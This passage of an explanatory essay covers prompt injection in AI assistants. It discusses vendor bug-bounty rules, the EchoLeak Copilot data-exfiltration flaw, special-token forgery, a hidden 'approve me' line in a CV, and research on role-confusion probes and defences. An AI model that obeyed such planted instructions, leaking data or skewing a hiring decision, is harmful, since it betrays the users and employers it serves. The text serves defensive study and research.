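The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separates prompt injection from faults of content. Its 2024 generative AI risk profile has twelve categories, and it discusses prompt injection under information security, which is a separate category from harmful bias and confabulation, NIST's word for hallucination.

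### When does an injection count as a vulnerability?

Even when a catalogue describes a kind of flaw, companies that invite outside researchers to report flaws, often for a reward, still have to decide whether to treat a particular example as a vulnerability. According to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), this is difficult partly because flaws in AI often exploit systems that behave probabilistically, and because they fall outside traditional threat models.

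Most of the large AI companies judge an injection by what it achieves. In the November 2024 version of its severity rules for AI systems, Microsoft rates an injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to important. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft calls the injection a content-related issue and assesses it separately.

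Under these rules, Ben's line would probably count as a vulnerability if it made the assistant send mail from the employer's account, but not if it only raised his score. That is odd for a hiring tool, since the score may decide who gets the job. Microsoft also treats extracting a system prompt as out of scope, so it would not rate the recruiter's direct injection, which gets the assistant to reveal its secret scoring rules.

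Press reports on Google's AI bug bounty programme, which began in October 2025, seem to contradict each other. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections and jailbreaks as out of scope. But heise online's *Google: AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* lists injections as qualifying if the victim can't see them and they change the victim's account. As an example of an unauthorized action, it describes a doctored calendar entry that opens someone's smart shutters. Making the AI hallucinate doesn't qualify.

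The most likely explanation is that Google pays for the effects of an injection but not for the injection itself. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes the top category as requiring a change to the victim's account or data with "a clear security impact". SecurityWeek reports that attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval are also in scope.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a programme for safety problems that may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability, including prompt injection by third parties. To qualify, the attacker's text must hijack a victim's agent into doing something harmful or leaking sensitive information, and it must work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI runs occasional private programmes for some of them.

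A threshold like this makes reports easier to confirm, but it doesn't fit well with the idea of a security boundary. An injection that works one time in ten wouldn't meet it, even though an attacker could send that injection to many people.

Anthropic limits its programme to flaws in its infrastructure and code. The policy of 7 May 2026 excludes problems with a model's content and responses, including jailbreaks and hallucinations, and doesn't mention prompt injection by name. It does accept reports of ways to bypass the permission prompt that is meant to appear before Claude Code, the company's programming agent, runs certain commands. An injection that got a command past the permission prompt would therefore seem to qualify because of the bypass, regardless of what led the model to attempt the command.

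These rules are reasonable for deciding what to fix first, since a company can't treat every odd answer as an emergency. They work less well as a definition, because an attacker who controls an assistant's advice has crossed the same boundary as one who controls its mail tool. The harm may be as great if a person acts on the advice.

### Is the flaw in the model or in its permissions?

Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that the important flaw is that the software carrying out a model's requests treats those requests as permission. On this view, developers should treat the model as an untrusted component that might request anything.

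The paper separates two checks that developers often confuse. The first determines which tools an agent may use at all. "Capability" in the title refers to this, not to Hardy's token for a single file. The second determines whether the agent may make a particular call with the values it contains. For example, a payment agent may have permission to issue refunds but not to send this amount to this account. Checking the account number's format won't help, because an attacker's account number has the right format too.

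Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments. All three limited which tools an agent could use, but by default none checked the values in each call against a fixed policy and refused calls that failed. In a test with simulated payments, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain's default code carried it out.

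The prepared call simulated the output of a hijacked model, so the test shows what happens after an injection succeeds, not how often injections succeed. The paper doesn't claim that the toolkits are vulnerable. Their documented designs leave this check to the application developer, who can add it. The confused deputy problem arises when the developer connects a tool with real consequences and relies on the defaults.

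How often a model follows injected instructions still matters, because it determines how often the other safeguards have to stop an attack. Mellafe Zuvic cites tests of 27 models in which the injected text presented an unauthorized action as necessary for the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models.

Permissions also can't settle every case. A check on each of the recruiting assistant's calls could confirm that an invitation uses the approved wording and goes to a real applicant. Ben is a real applicant, so his invitation would pass. His line has corrupted the choice between him and Amina. The employer can't specify the right choice in a policy beforehand, because making that choice is the assistant's job.

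### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions about a user's work by searching their email, documents and chats. Researchers at Aim Security found it and reported it to Microsoft in early 2025. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public register of individual flaws rather than the kinds of flaw listed in the CWE.

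An outsider began the attack by emailing an employee instructions meant for the model. The employee didn't have to open the email. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot's search could retrieve the email and place it in the model's context alongside internal material. The model then followed the outsider's instructions and put some of that material into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser contacted the address automatically, as browsers do to load images, and this sent the material out of the company.

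The outsider was allowed to email the employee, but not to read the employee's files. Copilot was allowed to read those files on the employee's behalf. The attack therefore crossed the boundary between the sender's authority and the recipient's, just as Hardy's user reached the billing file through the compiler's licence. Anything Copilot could retrieve for that employee might have leaked, including emails, Teams chats and documents in OneDrive or SharePoint.

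Microsoft rated the flaw critical, in line with its rule for data theft that requires no action from the victim. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it said no customers had been affected. The CVE entry calls the flaw "AI command injection", a name that groups it with SQL injection and similar flaws, even though the damage depended on Copilot's access to the files.

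The kind of check on tool calls that Mellafe Zuvic recommends might well have missed EchoLeak. Copilot searched files it was allowed to search, and the data leaked when the browser displayed its answer. A defender could close this route by restricting which addresses the browser may contact. That would protect the files, but the model would be just as likely to follow unauthorised instructions in an email.

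Asking the user for permission doesn't always help either. In August 2026, GCVE published a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools that could let a prompt injection bypass the consent step for an agent's command-line access.

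## Why does a transformer not enforce the line between trusted and untrusted text?

Suppose the employer instructs the recruiting assistant to approve applicants with five years' experience, and the hidden line in Ben's CV is an instruction to approve him. The word "approve" appears in both instructions, but only the first has the employer's authority. The model inside the assistant is a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current chat models. Following the word through the network shows where its source could matter.

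### One word, one list of numbers

A transformer starts by replacing each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the list has 2,560 numbers. The embeddings come from a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary, so "approve" gets the same row wherever it appears. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that the embedding therefore can't show whether a token belongs to an instruction or to data. The model has to learn during training to infer that from the context.

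System prompts and user messages share much of their vocabulary. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) compared collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages from a chat dataset. Between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the messages, depending on how the model splits text into tokens. The remaining tokens offer little protection, since a user can type any ordinary word.

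The model also receives each token's position. The employer's "approve" might be token 60 and Ben's might be token 900. Position is a useful clue to who wrote a word because developers usually put their rules first, but it doesn't identify the writer. In an application with a long system prompt, token 900 could be part of the developer's rules.

### How attention mixes the employer's words with Ben's

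The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-4B). Each layer produces a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every position. Through attention, each position collects information from itself and the positions before it. The hidden state at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token, such as the first digit of Ben's score.

Pant and colleagues split the attention step into a trusted part and an untrusted part. In simplified notation:

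$$m_c = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{cj}\,v_j \;+\; \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{cj}\,v_j, \qquad v_j = W_V h_j$$

Here *c* is the position that collects information, and *j* runs over the positions it collects from. *T* is the set of trusted positions, such as the employer's rules, and *U* is the set of untrusted ones, such as the CV. The hidden state of position *j* from the layer below is *h<sub>j</sub>*. *W<sub>V</sub>* is a grid of learned numbers that converts *h<sub>j</sub>* into *v<sub>j</sub>*, the information to pass on. The weight *α<sub>cj</sub>* sets how much of *v<sub>j</sub>* goes into the resulting mixture, *m<sub>c</sub>*, and all the weights for *c* add up to 1.

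The split into *T* and *U* exists only in the analysis. The model computes a single sum, with the same *W<sub>V</sub>* for every position. A real layer runs several such sums in parallel, adds the results to the position's existing numbers and processes the total further, but none of these steps checks who wrote the text.

The weights come from scores. For each pair of positions, the model calculates a score *s* from their two hidden states, which measures how relevant one is to the other. It then turns the scores into weights:

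$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

Suppose there are only two positions, a trusted token with a score of 1 and an untrusted token with a score of 3. Since *e*<sup>1</sup> is about 2.72 and *e*<sup>3</sup> is about 20.09, the weights are 2.72/22.81, or about 0.12, and 20.09/22.81, or about 0.88. If the trusted token's information pushes towards rejection by 1 unit and the untrusted token's pushes towards approval by 1 unit, the mixture favours approval by 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 units. Swapping the trusted and untrusted labels would not change this result, because the formula contains only scores.

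The assistant has to read Ben's CV to score it, so a large weight on untrusted text isn't a fault in itself. Pant and colleagues note that a model that gave untrusted text no weight would be useless. The problem is that a fact about Ben's experience and a command to approve him reach the score through the same sum.

When a chat model processes a sequence, a mask sets the attention weight of every later position to exactly zero, so no wording in a later token can alter the hidden state of an earlier one. The standard design has no comparable rule based on where text came from. The model can learn to give Ben's command a very low score, but the exponential that converts scores to weights never reaches zero, and the score depends partly on the hidden states of Ben's own words. Ben can therefore change the command's weight by rewording it.

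### A protected label is not a permission

Role tags are meant to supply the missing information about sources. Their first weakness was that an attacker could sometimes type them. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's explanation of how this happens. In Microsoft's Phi-3-mini model, the special token 32001 opens an assistant message. If a stranger's text contains the characters for this token, a careless program converts them into it, and the model receives a genuine tag that the stranger wrote.

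This flaw is like SQL injection and has a similarly complete fix. With a different setting, the same program converts the same characters into six ordinary tokens, none of which is 32001. Willison wrote in 2024 that many implementations got this wrong, although Hugging Face's library had offered the setting since August 2023. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, includes code that always encodes typed markers as ordinary text. The May 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024) states that the application, not the model, always sets a message's role.

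An attacker can forge such markers if they are plain-text tags, or if a careless program lets strangers' text contain reserved tokens. Pant and colleagues call the markers forgeable because they belong to the same vocabulary as everything else, but serving software can prevent forgery by keeping reserved tokens out of strangers' text. In the recruiting assistant, a careful developer can guarantee that Ben's CV arrives between genuine tool tags and that nothing in the CV can close them early.

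The guarantee covers only the label. Inside the model, the tool tag is another token with an embedding and a score, and it affects the output through the same weighted sum as Ben's words. The tag is evidence about the source of the text, and the model learns from examples how much weight to give it. An operating system, by contrast, blocks a program from writing to a file without permission, whatever the program's request contains.

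A model can follow instructions in untrusted text even when that text is correctly labelled. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) reserved special tokens to separate the developer's prompt from the data, removed any copies of those tokens from the data, and trained models to ignore instructions in the data. Hand-written attacks then succeeded less than 2% of the time. An attack that used the model's internal calculations to search for effective wording still succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97% without the defence. The attacker never forged a separator in these tests, so the labels were correct even when the attacks succeeded.

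OpenAI makes the same distinction for a less sensitive matter, the format of an answer. In its guide to the gpt-oss models, OpenAI (2025) warns that describing the required format in the prompt only influences the model. To guarantee the format, the developer has to enforce it during generation, for example by ruling out every token that would break it. This works because a program can check whether a token fits the format, but the same method can't be used for an invitation to Ben because a program can't check what prompted it.

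In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) compare training a model never to do something with the no-execute bit in computer processors. Once the operating system marks a region of memory as data, the processor will not run anything stored there as code. Training gives only a statistical assurance, which depends on the input and the surrounding context. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on that basis.

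### Where the habit of obeying comes from

Nothing in the design stops the model from following Ben's line, and its tendency to do so comes from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in web pages, books and code. This text has no marks to show which parts are instructions or who was entitled to give them. But a request in it often comes just before text that fulfils it, as an exercise comes before its solution, so a model must learn this pattern to predict well.

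A model with only this training is an unreliable assistant. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a model asked for the sum of one and one might respond with another sum, as if continuing a worksheet. Early users worked around this by typing a label for each speaker, which made an answer the most likely continuation. Developers later replaced the typed labels with special tokens. Role tags were therefore first used to get the model to answer at all, and were only later needed to show whose instructions count.

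Developers next use instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good responses. Chen and colleagues regard the standard form of this training as a core contributor to prompt injection. *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (AIhub, 2025), an article on their work, attributes injection both to input that does not separate the prompt from data and to training that teaches models to follow instructions anywhere in that input.

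A model could learn to follow requests only from people entitled to make them, or to follow anything that reads like a request. If every request in the training examples comes from someone entitled to make it, both rules produce the same responses and receive the same reward, so training does not favor the narrower rule. Training can teach the difference only through examples in which the two rules lead to different responses, such as a document containing a command that the model should ignore.

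If this account is right, ordinary instruction tuning should make models more obedient to planted text, but the evidence is mixed. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) planted comments asking for insecure code in unfinished programs and had ten code-writing models complete them. On average, the four models without instruction tuning produced vulnerable code 86.5% of the time, and the six with it 84.5%. In three pairs of models that shared the same pretraining, tuning lowered the rate each time, by at most about eight percentage points. However, the test was biased towards obedience because the prompt asked the models to complete the parts marked by such comments, which in effect told them to follow the comments.

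Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, found a larger drop. They gave Qwen3-4B the role of a customer service agent and sent it messages telling it to abandon that role. The version with only pretraining complied 65% of the time, and the finished version 28%. The finished version may have had safety training as well as instruction tuning, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

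Instruction tuning can also change how much each role influences a model. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) tested four open models with false claims and found that tuning made text in the user role more influential and text in the assistant role less so, though believing a false claim isn't the same as obeying a command.

These results suggest that models already tend to act on requests in their input after pretraining, before any instruction tuning. Tuning makes them better at carrying out requests, but it makes them more selective only if the training examples include requests they should ignore.

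A model's skill also affects whether it follows injected instructions. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tested models that answer questions about a passage containing a planted instruction. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, mostly stuck to its task, mainly because it couldn't carry out the planted instruction. Qwen3-32B followed planted instructions nearly every time.

Developers wouldn't want a model to ignore every instruction in tool output, because people rarely put everything the model needs into the first request. The recruiter might ask the assistant to score applicants "using the guide in the shared folder". The guide arrives as tool output, just as the CV does, and the assistant can't do the task as asked without following it. Christodorescu and colleagues call this ability dynamic instruction following. An agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool, and an agent asked to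 summarize a software issue may sensibly decide to summarize a second issue that the first depends on. They compare this ability to web pages loading code from other sites, which browsers allow but confine with several layers of restrictions. They distinguish a useful change of plan from an injection by where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the plan.

### Can a model tell instructions from data?

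Attention can carry information from the tags in the input to the words they enclose, so the common claim that language models "cannot" tell instructions from data is too strong if taken literally. At Ben's "approve", a layer could give a high score to the tool tag before the CV, which would add to the word's hidden state the fact that it came from a tool. A later layer could use that fact to lower the word's score as a command. If the untrusted token in the two-position example scored −3 instead of 3, its weight would fall from 0.88 to about 0.02.

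Models make some use of role tags. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, gave GPT-3.5 a system prompt with rules about when to refuse, followed by a user request that broke them. They added one sentence telling the model to drop the rules, either at the end of the system message or at the start of the user message. These positions are almost the same, so the main difference was which side of the role tags the sentence fell on. GPT-3.5 always refused when the sentence was in the user message, but refused only 74% of the time when it was in the system message, where it had the authority to change the rules.

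Training meant to strengthen that distinction can erase it. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on examples designed to teach it the ranking of roles, it refused more than 99% of the time wherever the sentence appeared. It had apparently learned to refuse in response to the sentence, regardless of its source.

Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in a Llama model that they had trained to treat system text as instructions and user text as data. When they swapped the contents of the two roles, the model's answers hardly changed, because it was identifying instructions by the type of task they described. After they added swapped examples to the training, the model instead treated whatever came nearest the start of the input as the instruction. In one test, placing a few harmless sentences before the system prompt's main rule cut the model's success rate against an attack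 from 100% to below 50%. The researchers suspect that the tags marking each role are a weak signal because text in that format is rare in pretraining.

Pant and colleagues measured the distance between the hidden states that Llama 3.1 8B produced for system prompts and for user messages. It rose from 0.61 at the embeddings to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last layer they measured. The model represents the two kinds of text differently, but the texts also differ in subject and style, so this doesn't show that the model tracks who wrote them. Wen and colleagues could detect an attack from a model's first layer onwards, but recognizing text that looks like an attack doesn't require identifying its source.

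A standard transformer can learn to use the tags, but nothing in its design guarantees that it will use them on every input. Pant and colleagues prove a version of this for models that process trusted and untrusted text together, though their assumptions might not hold for a redesigned model. For the recruiting assistant, much depends on which other cues the model has learned to use alongside the tags, because Ben controls the wording of his CV even though the software controls the tags.

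## How does a model judge who is speaking?

When the recruiting assistant obeys Ben's hidden line, the model may have represented the line internally as the recruiter's words, despite the tool tag around the CV. Or it may have represented the line correctly as tool output and acted on it anyway. Ben gets the same email in both cases, so the model's output doesn't show which failure occurred. Ye and colleagues therefore examined the hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token, and concluded that the first failure is the main one. They call it role confusion, meaning that the model treats text as coming from the role it sounds like, whatever its tag.

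### Role probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's hidden states. A probe trained to predict roles from ordinary conversations may not show how the tags affect the model, because tags and wording are correlated in those conversations. Text in user tags usually looks like a question or a request, so the probe could score well just by recognizing questions.

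Ye and colleagues avoided this by holding the text constant. They took 250 passages from two large collections of web text and made five copies of each, wrapping each copy in the tags for a different role (system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool). The reasoning role holds the working notes that some models write before they answer. Because the copies contain the same words, any consistent difference between their hidden states must come from the tags. Some roles need extra text in front of them, so the researchers added filler to the others to stop the probe from learning position instead of role.

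They ran the copies through the model, discarded the tag tokens, and trained a separate probe for each layer on the tokens that remained. For a token with hidden state *h<sub>t</sub>*, the probe gives each role *r* a probability:

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h_t + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'}}}$$

Here *w<sub>r</sub>* is a learned list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, and *b<sub>r</sub>* is a single learned number. The product *w<sub>r</sub>* · *h<sub>t</sub>* measures how far the hidden state points in the direction associated with role *r*. Ye and colleagues call a token's probability for the user role its Userness, and define Toolness, Systemness and Assistantness the same way. They call the probability for reasoning CoTness, after "chain of thought".

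The researchers accepted a probe only if it was accurate on web text it had not been trained on and on real conversations with correct tags. In those conversations, the tags and the wording point to the same speaker, so accuracy there can't show which of them the probe responds to. To find out, they had to use text in which the two pointed to different speakers.

### When the tag and the wording disagree

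In their first test, Ye and colleagues used one short conversation about growing tomatoes that gpt-oss-20b had taken part in. They scored it under three conditions: with its correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. The table gives the average score of each kind of text for its original role.

| Original source | Score | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
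| Model's reasoning | CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant's replies | Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The reasoning kept 85% of its CoTness inside user tags, and its Userness was only 2%, so tags alone don't determine these scores. Because the probe had learned only the effect of tags, reasoning-style wording must shift the hidden states in the same direction as a reasoning tag does, and by more than the user tag shifts them the other way.

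One conversation is little evidence, so the researchers repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations. The user messages came from public collections, and each model wrote its own replies. This time they put everything inside tool tags, where an agent would find the text of a web page. The table shows the probes' results for the user messages.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
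|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

These figures are average probabilities, not the share of messages that a probe classified as user text. The tool tags lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points, but the wording affected it far more.

A whole conversation inside tool tags is an extreme case, because every turn offers clues about who is speaking. A command hidden in a web page is more like Ben's line. Across 100 attacks of that kind, the hidden command averaged 51% Userness and about 33% Toolness, so the confusion was still present but much less complete.

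### From internal scores to obedience

The scores matter for security only if they are related to what a model does. Ye and colleagues tested this by asking an agent built on gpt-oss-20b to summarize a web page that contained a command to send a file of simulated passwords to an outside server. The command was identical in all 212 versions, and only the text around it varied. The command was attributed to the user in some versions, to a tool in others, and to no source in the rest.

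Versions of the command that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Stating the source in plain text, which anyone can do, raised the command's Userness, as a genuine user tag does.

Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest Userness band and 70% of the time in the highest. Claiming to be the user might make an attack more effective for reasons unrelated to Userness, so the researchers also fitted a statistical model that accounted for the claimed role. Among versions that claimed the same role, each 10-percentage-point rise in Userness still multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. Ye and colleagues found a similar relationship when untrusted text imitated a model's own reasoning.

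All 1,000 attempts targeted one model, gpt-oss-20b, which is rather vulnerable. In a separate test, ordinary injections succeeded 26% of the time against it and no more than 2% of the time against the other models. Userness may predict less in models where such attacks rarely succeed.

### Position as a cue for system text

Position is a cue as well as wording. To find out what makes text register as system text, Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, 100 tokens in. The untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100% Systemness, although none of it was system text. The score then fell almost steadily with distance from the beginning, and the genuine system prompt scored about 5%.

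In the recruiting assistant, this cue works against Ben because his CV comes late in the prompt. But it also weakens any rule that the employer places far down a long prompt, and it may contribute to the fall in compliance over long conversations. Ye and colleagues tested this only on gpt-oss-20b, and other models may behave differently because developers train them to handle system prompts in different ways.

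The same scores partly predict which instruction the model follows when two conflict. Ye and colleagues gave the model 160 prompts in which the system message and the user message made incompatible demands. They measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of one outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ratio of Systemness to Userness had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length.

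*Who is In Charge?* (2025) describes probes trained directly to predict which side of a conflict a model would obey. They scored above 0.89 in every setting. The comparison is rough because the prompts were different, but it suggests that the role a model assigns to a text only partly determines which side it obeys.

### Perceiving a role or remembering an attack

A model can resist an injection in two ways. It can represent the CV's role as tool output and therefore ignore any command in it, or it can recognize the injection as a kind of text it was trained to ignore.

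Perceiving the source of a command and matching it to a remembered pattern would both stop a familiar command in Ben's CV. Only perception should stop one that nobody has tried before, because a correct representation of the source doesn't depend on how Ben phrases the command. If the model relies on remembered patterns, he can keep rewording the command until nothing matches.

Remembering also makes a model less useful to legitimate users. Ye and colleagues point out that a model trained to distrust requests to upload files must also distrust them when they come from its user. The GPT-3.5 model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned had this problem and refused to drop its rules even when instructed to in the system message, which had the authority to change them.

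Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist prompt injection by remembering known attacks. They note that skilled human attackers succeed almost every time against models with near-perfect scores on fixed tests. Their conclusion seems too strong, because a persistent attacker would also beat a model that could perceive who was speaking, but imperfectly. In their own agent experiment, the command never changed, so memory of it can't explain why it worked 2% of the time in one score band and 70% in another. The low-scoring versions probably failed because the model's perception worked and it did not represent them as the user's words.

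A mixture of the two is more likely, and Gupta and Tembey's *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) offers some support for it. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and used AUC to measure how well several internal signals distinguished the attacks from harmless text. One signal came from PIShield, which is trained to detect injections, and another came from a role probe adapted from Ye and colleagues' method.

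| Signal | Model | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection present (PIShield) | Qwen | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| Injection present (PIShield) | Gemma | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Role probe | Qwen | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Role probe | Gemma | 0.802 | 0.757 |

The detector was better at identifying failed attacks, and the role probe was better at identifying successful ones. This would be expected if models resist the injections they recognize and follow the ones that pass for privileged text. But differences in wording, length or type between the successful and failed attacks could also produce this pattern. Gupta and Tembey, who say their work is not a strict reproduction, measured Systemness, while Ye and colleagues' agent experiment used Userness.

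### Training without attacks

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it, only on harmless examples and then tested them on attacks, so the models could not succeed by remembering attacks from fine-tuning.

In each training example, the system message set a task, and the user message could be read either as material for that task or as a separate request. In one example, the task was to classify a question as calling for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user message asked what would happen if humans could live forever. The correct response was to classify the question, not answer it. The roughly 2,300 examples covered 50 tasks.

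In the test, the system message told the model to grant access only to users who gave the right password. The attacks came from Gandalf and TensorTrust, two online games in which players try to get a model to break its instructions. Before fine-tuning, Llama responded correctly to 10% of the attacks in one Gandalf set and none in the other. After fine-tuning, it responded correctly to 90% and 86%. On two TensorTrust sets, its rate of correct responses rose from 4% to only 33%.

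The Llama model relied on a shortcut, a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in training. It identified instructions by the type of task they described, so its Gandalf scores don't prove that it had learned to separate roles, though such scores would normally be taken as proof.

Adding training examples that swapped the system and user contents removed that shortcut, and the TensorTrust scores rose to 96% for attacks that try to extract the system prompt and 72% for attacks that try to gain access. The retrained model relied on closeness to the start of the text instead.

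The harmless opening sentences that exposed this second shortcut might have distracted the model by their meaning, so the researchers ran two tests to rule this out. In one, they inserted blank tokens before the task. In the other, they changed only the position numbers that the model receives with the tokens. In both, the model gradually stopped treating the task as an instruction as the task's distance from the start grew. This agrees with the Systemness experiment, which used a different model and measured hidden states instead of behaviour.

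More training examples can also remove the second shortcut, but Wang and colleagues expect others to replace it, because each batch of examples rules out one wrong cue without making the right one easier to learn.

### Repair by changing position numbers

Their repair strengthens the right cue. Normally, if the last system token has position number *k*, the first user token has *k* + 1. Wang and colleagues gave it the number

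$$k + 1 + d$$

where *d* is a fixed gap. With *k* = 8 and *d* = 512, the user's text begins at position 521 instead of 9. The numbers still run in order within each message, so the model can follow the sequence of words as before. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the same harmless examples with the new numbering.

The gap has two advantages over a tag. It changes the position number of every user token, while a tag only adds a few tokens at the edges of a message. And the software around the model assigns these numbers, so an attacker can't change them by rewording the message. Models already rely on position to judge who is speaking, and the gap makes that cue match the true source.

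The table shows how often the models responded correctly to attacks after training on the original examples, without the swapped ones.

| Attacks | Llama, normal numbering | Llama, with gap | Gemma, normal numbering | Gemma, with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, first set | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf, second set | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust, extracting the prompt | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
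| TensorTrust, gaining access | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped most where the models had been weakest, though Llama got slightly worse on one set. Training the role tags to be more distinctive made little difference. On ordinary password checks, Llama's accuracy fell from 98% to 96% or 97%, depending on the size of the gap. When the training data included swapped examples, the gap also made both models rely less on closeness to the start.

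This improves how well models learn roles, but it is not yet a security boundary. Even with the gap, Llama gave the wrong response to 63% of the TensorTrust attacks that tried to gain access. For Llama, the swapped examples helped more than the gap on both TensorTrust sets. The attackers also never adapted to the new numbering, and the experiment covered only two roles. The user's text contained no legitimate instructions, so an agent that must follow a scoring guide from a shared folder faces a harder problem.

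### Does role confusion cause injection?

These probes can find a role only if it has a distinct direction in the hidden states. Ye and colleagues found strong separation between user and assistant text in every model they tested. Reasoning separated less often, but it did so unusually well in gpt-oss-20b, so the 85% figures for reasoning come from a favourable case. The researchers probed only open models, of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, because outsiders can't read the hidden states of closed ones.

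A high Userness score also doesn't prove that the model no longer encodes the real tag. The probe's probabilities must add up to 100%, so strong user-style wording lowers Toolness even if the hidden state still encodes the tool tag in another direction. Ye and colleagues write that the boundary "does not exist in latent space" (the hidden states), but their results support a weaker claim, that wording outweighs the tag along the directions the probes measure.

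The most disputed point is whether the confusion causes the obedience or only accompanies it. Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), repeated the imitated-reasoning experiment on gpt-oss-20b and got main results in the same direction as the originals. Mogford then compared the question to a thermometer, which can predict who is ill even though cooling it cures nobody. To test for a causal link, Mogford left the text unchanged and pushed the hidden states along the probe's direction to see whether the attack's success would change.

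The intervention had little effect, but the test was too weak to settle the question. Pushing along a direction computed from the difference between successful and failed attacks, which should have worked, also had little effect. Replacing the hidden states of the attacker's text with those of a plainly worded version cut the attack success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size cut it just as much. With only 16 prompts and one model, Mogford left the question open.

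Charles Ye replied under the username charlescye that the probes' directions are measurements of role confusion, not the cause itself, and that the team's early attempts at pushing hidden states had not given robust results. Ye bases the case for causation on the agent experiment, which kept the command fixed and took the score before the model responded. Anything else that explained both the score and the response would have to vary with genuine tags when the text is constant, respond to false claims about the source, and influence obedience. Ye argues that anything meeting all three conditions is either the perceived role or part of it.

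This is a good argument, but the words "a part of it" leave room for doubt. User tags normally surround requests, so they might activate a feature that means "act on this" and carries no information about who is speaking. That feature would also meet all three conditions. In that case, a repair that taught the model to identify every source correctly could still leave it acting on text that reads like a request.

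Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, intervened more precisely. They first found the direction *d*, of length 1, that separates commands a user wants carried out from the same commands supplied as text to summarize. Probes could read this difference with an AUC of 0.92 even when quotation marks, length and position gave no help. The researchers then took pairs of requests, one needing a weather tool and one a calculator, and copied only the part of the hidden state that lies along *d* from one run into the other:

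$$h' = h + d\,\bigl(d \cdot (h^{D} - h)\bigr)$$

Here *h* is the original hidden state and *h<sup>D</sup>* is the one from the other run. In layers 18 to 22 of Qwen-2.5-7B, copying one part of *h<sup>D</sup>* into *h* changed the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of 100 pairs. Copying everything except that part changed it in 4% to 7%. In layers 8 to 16, copying the part never changed the choice, although probes could already detect the role there.

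So the direction can affect what a model does, which Mogford's test could not establish. But both requests in each pair were genuine instructions that differed only in the tool they needed. The edit shows that the choice is sensitive to this direction, but it does not show that the model normally uses the direction to decide whose command to follow.

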